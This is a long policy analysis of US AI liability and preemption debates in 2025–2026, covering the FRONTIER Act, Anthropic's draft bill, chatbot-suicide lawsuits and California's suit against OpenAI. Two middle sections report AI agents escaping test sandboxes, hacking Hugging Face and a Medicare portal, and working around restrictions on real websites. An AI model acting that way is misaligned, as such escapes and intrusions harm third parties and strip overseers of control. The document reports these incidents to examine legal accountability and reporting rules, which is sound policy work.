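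People draw opposite lessons from the history of internet platforms. A writer in Tech Policy Press argues that Section 230 gave companies near-total immunity and encouraged toxic content, and that preemption would repeat the mistake. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* treats the internet laws as a successful precedent and argues for separating the liability of users from that of researchers. It suggests starting with "good samaritan" protections for developers of language models. Section 230 has a similar provision, which protects websites that remove offensive material in good faith. That provision carries over to AI fairly well, since a developer should not be worse off for trying to block dangerous requests, but it doesn't justify protecting a developer that never tried.

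### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), the act would classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by a defective one could sue. Hawley compared this to a parent's right to sue the maker of a defective toy car.

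The bill would also bind deployers, meaning anyone who operates an AI product for personal or commercial purposes. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. If the developer had no money or was beyond the court's reach, the deployer might have to pay instead and then try to recover the money. A small American company that built an app on a Chinese model might have to pay for that model's flaws. That would hurt the startups that Andreessen Horowitz wants to protect, though it would also give them a reason to choose their suppliers carefully. The bill would stop developers from using contracts to make deployers give up their rights.

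The White House lacked full support from its own party on liability for AI harms. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft called the Trump America AI Act two days before the administration released its framework, and Alston & Bird lists developers' liability and the repeal of Section 230 among the points where the two differed. A 2026 Senate proposal that Barnes & Thornburg describes would combine product liability with a duty of care for chatbots and fine advanced AI developers at least $1 million a day for skipping federal evaluations. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that in October a House Democrat proposed another draft that would help people sue developers.

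Lyons (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, objects to liability rules written specifically for AI. Lyons argues that general legal principles already govern harmful conduct, and that heavier penalties for AI would deter people from adopting it and favor large companies over startups and nonprofits. This is a fair criticism of a law that punishes a biased hiring decision more severely when software made it. It applies less to the AI LEAD Act, which would mostly put AI under the liability rules that already apply to products such as toys.

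A bigger problem, according to Just Security, is that industry advocates tell legislators existing law is enough, while developers sued over chatbots argue that a chatbot is a service not covered by product liability and that they owe users no duty of care in negligence. Defendants are entitled to make whatever arguments they have, and they are not always the same companies as the advocates. Still, if the advocates and the defendants both succeeded, nobody could make the developer pay.

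According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the House's June draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, including product liability claims. Her office's summary of the later FRONTIER Act mentions only generally applicable laws, which should include negligence and product liability. But the Supreme Court blocked the airbag lawsuit in 2000 even though Congress had preserved common-law claims. A developer whose licensed assessor had approved its precautions might argue that a jury could not call them careless.

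### Foreseeable misuse and the chatbot deaths

Product liability law does not excuse a manufacturer just because the customer misused the product. Since the late 1960s, American courts have expected carmakers to design for crashes, which are predictable even though they are not an intended use of a car. In many states, a plaintiff must show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable danger. The manufacturer has a good defense if nobody could have predicted the misuse. When the misuse is a crime, courts are more willing to blame the criminal alone, but the manufacturer may still be liable if the crime was predictable.

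Suppose a chatbot company could add a system that notices when a user is talking about suicide, stops the role-play and directs the person to help. The system would cost $20 million a year and prevent 10 deaths. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $100 million, and a jury would probably call the system a reasonable design. If it also cut off 2 million harmless conversations a year, the company could count the lost conversations as a harm, but each would have to be valued at $40 to cancel out the remaining $80 million benefit.

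Judges first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let a mother proceed with most of her lawsuit against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

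A second lawsuit raises the question of misuse more directly. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reported that the parents of a 16-year-old Californian had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son before he killed himself. In its answer that November, OpenAI blamed the boy's misuse of the product, which broke its terms of use. If anything, those terms suggest that the misuse was foreseeable, because a company that forbids conversations about self-harm, and trains its model to respond to them with offers of help, knows that some users will start them.

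State governments have since sued as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its attorney general calls the company's practices a "dangerous public nuisance" and wants to hold Altman personally liable. The state also cites chat logs connected to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report. By November, at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and its dangerous advice to adults.

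The White House clause would treat these cases differently depending on whether the death was a murder or a suicide. A murder would count as a third party's unlawful conduct. Suicide is not a crime, so the death of a boy who killed himself after talking to a chatbot would probably not count, and a state could still act. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly validated his delusions about her. On a broad reading of the clause, a state could penalize OpenAI for its part in the son's death but not in the mother's, even if the same conversations led to both.

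### When nobody misused the model

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities, but nobody had told the agent to attack Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin mentioned an incident of this kind that week when she argued for the FRONTIER Act.

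In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In October Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

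Google had a similar problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May.

In these cases the developer was also the deployer and the user, so there is no separate wrongdoer to punish. Criminal law is a poor fit because most computer crimes require intent, and the engineers running a test did not intend the break-in. AI Frontiers discusses a presumption that would help plaintiffs whose claims depend on a state of mind, but a legislature or a court would have to adopt it first.

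Product liability also fits poorly. It normally applies to companies that sell a product, and OpenAI had not released the model that attacked Hugging Face. The AI LEAD Act might therefore have done little for Hugging Face, which would probably have to prove negligence. Hugging Face could also ask a court to treat the tests like blasting with explosives, where a company must pay for damage to its neighbors even if it was careful. Courts apply that rule to only a few unusually dangerous activities, and a plaintiff would have to persuade a judge to include AI testing.

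Legislators had also focused mostly on released products. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in such a test, with an unreleased model. SB 3444's conditions also referred to a model's release, so it is unclear how the Illinois shield would have applied to a catastrophe that began in a laboratory.

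### California v. OpenAI

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, was among the first state officials to act on the Hugging Face attack. In August he announced a subpoena to OpenAI over what his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight". California opened an investigation in September, and Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court.

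In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office says the Hugging Face attack lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents. The state also alleges that agents gained access to government databases holding sensitive health information, and that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

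OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state says the company has otherwise answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and heavily redacted letters.

The state makes two legal claims. The first is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of the community. California courts have extended it to companies that promoted lead paint while knowing the danger. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend it to an opioid maker, partly because the company did not control the drugs after it sold them. California's claim is stronger on that point, since OpenAI was running the tests itself. It is weaker on harm to the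 public, because the best-documented victim is a single company. The state will probably have to rely on the danger to others, such as the power grids and hospitals that the complaint mentions.

The second claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived people by promising strict controls on its tests while knowing that the controls were poor. This is a more ordinary case for a consumer protection office and may be easier to prove, because a court can compare the company's public statements with its internal records.

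Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 escapes as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000, which would hardly matter to OpenAI. If it counted each customer who read a misleading statement as a violation, the total could be enormous.

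Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be picking on one company for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face incident, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Other developers have had similar incidents, as he says, but a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for not carrying radios, even though hardly any tugboats had them. If every leading laboratory knew that its agents might escape, it is also harder to argue that the escape was unforeseeable. Pusateri's complaint is a better argument for a rule that binds every developer than for taking no action against OpenAI.

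OpenAI has disputed the state's account of its conduct in the press, but the court has not yet tested any of the allegations.

### What the incidents change for use rules

Andreessen Horowitz's case for use rules rests partly on the claim that existing law already covers most AI harms. California's lawsuit gives that claim some support, because Bonta was able to sue a frontier developer under two general laws, without a statute about AI. But the lawsuit does more to weaken the claim that developers are the wrong target. OpenAI built the agent, ran it and chose the environment it escaped from, so a rule that punished only users would still apply to OpenAI as the agent's user.

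Existing law also worked slowly and with little information. The state sued four months after the attack and says it still does not know the extent of the problem. SB 53 might not have helped, because it does not require reports of most break-ins that injure nobody. Under a reporting duty like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which covers every serious escape, officials would have learned about such incidents within days. A lawsuit can punish the company for the 80 escapes, but it is a poor way to find out about others.

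The incidents change very little about who is responsible when a person chose to do the harm, as in phone fraud, whether the criminal used an app or downloaded weights. They also don't affect disputes over software such as tenant-screening programs, where the deployer decides how to use the results.

The remedy in the California case could reopen the dispute over federal power. If the judge orders OpenAI to isolate its tests better, monitor its agents and report escapes to the state, the order will resemble a development rule, although it will come from a court applying general law. The June draft's protection for common-law remedies would help California defend such an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI could argue that any requirements for reports and outside audits are "new substantive obligations" that a state may not impose. An order to build a more secure testing environment would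 probably survive that challenge.

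## The 2026 elections and the proposal for a federal minimum

The FRONTIER Act was in committee in the autumn of 2026. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had split their June draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject, and the safety rules went to Energy and Commerce. On September 17 Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November. He thought the House could combine the bills and vote on them in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

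In the meantime, President Trump created a White House accord in September with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as a voluntary, nonbinding pledge. It asks companies to monitor their models' abilities, hire independent auditors and have a board committee oversee the reports.

### Anthropic's draft bill

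Anthropic had also been showing its own draft bill to a few congressional offices. Politico published the text on October 16. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft would require frontier developers to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Most of these requirements resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. The two bills differ most on who checks the developers and how the government could stop a dangerous model.

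Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would register with the department and assess the companies' models. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the department would not license evaluators or set standards for them, and that they could certify themselves. Bullock expects such evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available." He had raised a similar concern about the Illinois audits, but Illinois could argue that a state has limited capacity to supervise auditors, and that argument is harder to make for a federal bill.

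To block a model, the department would have to ask a federal court in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

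If an evaluator found that a model already on sale could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, both bills would give the evaluator 72 hours to tell the department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could then order the company to stop immediately if the danger left no time for notice. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have to write up its evidence and persuade a judge, and people could keep using the model in the meantime.

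Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. The Commerce Department's order in June had kept its most advanced models off the market for nearly three weeks, and the administration had barred the company from Pentagon contracts in February, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Bullock, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, acknowledged that an emergency power would be the easiest for a president who disliked one AI company to abuse. The FRONTIER Act allows 45-day provisional orders and does little to prevent such abuse.

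Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics by comparing the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that a judge can restrain an unsafe workplace without first notifying the employer, and that a mistake about a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He would let the government stop the model first and the company challenge the order quickly in court. That seems a better compromise than either bill, because the company would get to a judge sooner and the model would be off sale in the meantime.

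It is also unclear how much the draft would have protected Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. Cimino said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. The June order used export controls, so if he is right, the administration could issue another order like it.

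Critics also disliked the threshold. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) argued that the government could not regulate a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. That overstates the problem, because the threshold limits only the power to block a model. Other duties and lawsuits would remain. Cimino said Anthropic had copied the figures from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He added that the draft would require a report whenever a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. SB 53 does not require such a report.

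The part of the draft on state law drew the most anger. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would displace state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child safety laws in place. It would also stop states from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe, whether by statute or by court order. Calvin thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The clause could have mattered soon, because eight states suing OpenAI had asked courts to halt its testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards.

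In June Anthropic had said that without a strong federal law, "states should retain full authority to legislate". Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a post by Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores pointed out that Anthropic's June framework opposed preemption unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's own proposals. He judged the draft bill weaker than the framework, so by Anthropic's standard it should not have preempted any state laws.

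Cimino conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and said the company would rewrite it. He wanted it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down its models. He also said some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that put no limits on regulation. Anthropic was therefore negotiating partly with the Republican majority of October 2026, which had only a few weeks left to reach a deal.

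### The November elections

AI companies put money into the campaign as well as into lobbying. Mowshowitz quotes a report by the journalist Teddy Schleifer that Meta invested $65 million in its political effort on AI and then withdrew $25 million of it before the elections. Mowshowitz took the withdrawal as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing ground. Meta might have expected to lose, but it might also have thought its candidates were already safe or feared that voters would resent the spending.

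Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also took six governorships from Republicans, giving them 30 and their first majority since 2011. They won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The FRONTIER Act would give those offices power to help enforce it.

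Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. The poll combined the two subjects, so it doesn't distinguish voters worried about dangerous models from those worried about their electricity bills. It also doesn't show whether voters wanted Congress or their state legislature to write the rules.

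Individual races are hard to interpret for similar reasons. William Lawrence won a Michigan House seat after campaigning mainly against local data centers and also calling for a pause in AI development. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, whose safety bill the White House had called unfixable in February, beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. White House opposition evidently did not end his career. But Fiefia had also written a law that lets people move their social media data to rival services, and the primary result does not show how much each part of his record mattered to voters.

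The new majorities are large, but Trump can still veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If all Democrats voted together, they would still need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. They would need only four Republican senators to end debate. A law on frontier models will therefore probably need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

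### Trahan's outline

On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act. It would replace the July bill's bar on new state rules about risk disclosure, audits and incident reports with "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By the end of November Trahan had not released the full text.

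The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her position had become much stronger since June, when a Democrat who wanted federal safety rules had to offer Republicans preemption to get them. From January, her party will control the House committees.

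Obernolte said on November 22 that the outgoing Congress could still pass a bipartisan measure before the end of the year, since major parts of the package had cleared their committees and were waiting for a vote on the House floor, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). But the parts that had cleared by September came from the House Science Committee, which handles research and technology programs, so the House could pass them without settling anything about state safety laws.

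California was meanwhile considering rules that go well beyond SB 53. On November 18 Governor Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under these, the state could also cap the use of recursive self-improvement and order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Two years earlier Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would not have let the state order a shutdown without going to court. He leaves office in January, so the legislature and his successor will decide what to do with the recommendations.

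### Three state rules under a federal floor

The effect of a federal minimum depends on the kind of state rule. The table compares how the July bill, Anthropic's leaked draft and Trahan's outline would affect several rules that states have adopted or might adopt. The entries for the July bill are based on the assumption that "new" covers laws already in force, which the bill's text leaves uncertain.

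| State rule | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft | Trahan's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every serious incident within 24 hours | Falls | Falls | Survives |
| Report within 15 days, as in California | Falls | Falls | Falls, at least as to the deadline |
| Have an outsider judge the precautions of mid-sized developers | Falls | Falls, unless the rewrite saves it | Survives |
| Report the theft of a small biology model | Probably falls | Uncertain | Probably survives |
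| Obey a state order to shut down a dangerous model | Probably survives | Falls | Probably survives |

If Illinois shortened its reporting deadline to 24 hours for every incident, a developer could meet both that deadline and the July bill's usual 72-hour one by reporting within a day. A federal minimum would let the Illinois rule stand. A company might object that rushed reports are worse, much as Anthropic argued in 2024. A court would probably still consider the shorter deadline more protective, because a company can send a brief first notice and correct it later.

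California's existing 15-day deadline is weaker than the federal one, which would override it. If the federal rule overrides only the number of days, the state's emergency office would still receive reports, and sooner. If it overrides the whole reporting duty, the office would receive no reports under state law, and California would have to rely on its attorney general, who could opt in to receive the federal reports.

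Another difficulty is that the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois match the federal one. Published accounts of the outline describe what would happen to stronger and weaker state laws, but not to identical ones. Adding a phrase such as "at least as protective" would settle the question.

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year and has spent $2 billion on AI development over the past three years. Under the July bill, an auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, but nobody would have to judge whether its precautions were good enough. If California required that judgment, the July bill would block the requirement, while a federal minimum would allow it.

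The company could then face a patchwork of requirements. If the federal audit cost $1 million and California's assessment cost $3 million, it would pay $4 million a year. If New York and Illinois each required another $3 million assessment, it would pay $10 million. The states could avoid most of this cost by accepting one another's assessments, but an incident report filed under one of the three existing frontier laws doesn't satisfy the other two, so a company can't count on this.

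A state's audit rules can also be stricter than the federal bill's in one respect and looser in another. A state might choose the auditor itself, which would stop a company from picking a lenient one, but require an assessment only once a year. The federal bill would let very large developers choose their assessors but require a report at least every six months. A court could compare each feature separately, in which case the company would need both assessments, or compare the two systems as a whole, in which case the judge would have to decide whether independence matters more than frequency.

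The third case is a duty that the federal law lacks entirely, such as reporting the theft of a small biology model. A federal floor would probably let a state require that report. The Broadband Breakfast page *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes weaker state laws as giving way, but the state's requirement would not be weaker than federal law, because federal law would not require any report for that model.

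A state shutdown order is a harder case. It falls outside the three areas covered by the July bill's bar, so it would probably survive with or without a floor. But the bill also limits the federal power to suspend a model, with expiry dates, a hearing and a burden of proof on the secretary. Suppose the secretary suspends a model, decides after 30 days that the danger has passed, and lifts the order, while California keeps its own order in force. The company would argue that the state was frustrating a balance Congress had struck, much as Honda argued about airbags. California would reply that Congress had limited only federal officials. The bill would need to address state orders expressly to prevent that lawsuit.

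A state cap on recursive self-improvement raises the same question. Trahan's rewrite would make companies disclose and audit such work, while California might forbid some of it. A judge could treat the cap as a stricter version of the federal rule or as a separate subject, and it would survive either way. To defeat the cap, a company would have to argue that Congress required disclosure because it meant the work to continue.

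### Who decides what is more protective

Trahan's outline, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, does not specify who would make these comparisons. Unless the statute assigned the task, judges would make them, usually after a company sued a state or defended itself against a state penalty. That could take years, and different courts could reach different answers. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states had warned Congress that the technology industry would "weaponize" the three-year ban in court. A floor would give companies fewer grounds for legal challenges but would not eliminate them.

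Congress could instead let the Commerce Department decide, which would be faster and would produce one answer for the whole country. But the answer might change with the administration. Federal officials withdrew part of California's permission to set its own car emission rules in 2019, and their successors restored it in 2022. An agency can also hold an unusual view of what protects people. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed to treat some state discrimination laws as requiring deception, and an official who agreed could rule that such a law was less protective than no state law.

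Differing definitions also make the federal and state rules harder to compare. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws in some respects and more narrowly in others. Anyone comparing them would have to weigh a broad definition with a long deadline against a narrow definition with a short one.

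Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, suggested a way to avoid some of this at a conference on December 1. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he said Congress should match the strongest protections that states have adopted and then let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct disagreements. A judge would then mostly have to ask whether a company could obey both laws, which is much easier than deciding which law protects people better. Companies could still argue that a state law obstructed Congress's purposes, unless the statute ruled that argument out.

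### The governors' division of the work

The National Governors Association published its own principles on November 22. According to the association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), a council developed them to help states coordinate and to advise the incoming Congress. Two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah, led the council.

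The governors would divide the work by type of risk, according to *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The federal government would deal with national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI, and states would protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use it. The principles call for independent safety reviews of advanced models, reports of serious incidents, and federal and state rules that do not conflict or favor large companies over small ones. The governors also asked Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

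This is close to the division that Andreessen Horowitz and the White House had proposed, with national rules for development and state rules for use, but the governors want developers to face real duties under the national rules. California, New York and Illinois have laws on catastrophic risk from development. Read strictly, the governors' principles would let Congress take over that subject, provided the federal rules were serious.

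Utah's Fiefia takes almost the same position. He told the conference that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He still plans to reintroduce his own bill on safety plans and incident reports in the coming session, because Congress has not acted. He also objected to the three-year ban on state rules, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." That objection applies to the June draft, but the July bill has no expiry date, so it should worry him more.

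The division works best when one government can see both the cause of a harm and its victims. If an agent escapes from a test in California and copies records from a hospital in Indiana, the harm began in development, but the patients are Indiana residents. The governors' principles would let the federal government regulate testing, but Indiana officials would still want to know about the break-in quickly. A federal report that also went to the affected states would meet that need without a separate Indiana reporting deadline.

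Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, asked the new Congress for federal rules on risk assessment, testing and monitoring that build on state laws without overriding them. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, said a robust federal law on catastrophic risk would be preferable to 50 different state laws. State officials who defend their own laws often agree with the industry that one good national standard would be better, but they don't trust Congress to produce one.

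### The industry's case for one standard

Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued at the same conference for a consistent standard for companies in all 50 states. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said. He warned that states might define AI products differently, and that small businesses might withdraw from states where the rules became too difficult.

Schruers also gave an example of a conflict, which CCIA's $600 billion estimate of the savings from preemption had lacked. Some laws require services to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information a service may collect or keep to do so. A company might satisfy both by checking a document and deleting it at once, but the tension is real. It has little to do with frontier models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act expressly preserves laws protecting minors, so the conflict would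 remain even if Congress passed the bill unchanged. The same is true of the conflicting rules on chatbots in therapy and education that a CCIA colleague, Megan Stokes, mentioned to Capitol News Illinois.

Schruers's argument fits audits better. He said lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure, and suggested using standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. A definition would also help supporters of a federal minimum, because states can hardly agree that one audit is stricter than another until they agree on what an audit examines.

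CCIA has lost several recent fights. In May it asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. A federal floor would add a federal regulator and leave much of that fragmentation in place, so the industry has little reason to support Trahan's version. It might prefer a strict federal ceiling to a moderate federal floor, particularly if California adopts Newsom's recommendations. Trahan's allies could use that preference to bargain for tougher federal rules, though a ceiling would then have to satisfy the states that want to go further.

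### The last weeks of the old Congress

In November lawmakers were using the annual defense bill mainly to address a different AI issue, the export of advanced chips. Representatives of both parties wanted the bill to restrict sales to China, and Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding such provisions. The pressure came from a scandal over chip sales and the chief executive of Nvidia. Because the defense bill has to pass, supporters of preemption could also try to attach it there, as they did in 2025, but House leaders would need the defense committees to accept a fight they refused that year.

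Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and look into the causes of serious incidents.

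At the December 1 conference, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive, and Butler did not expect a president to sign a bill within a year.
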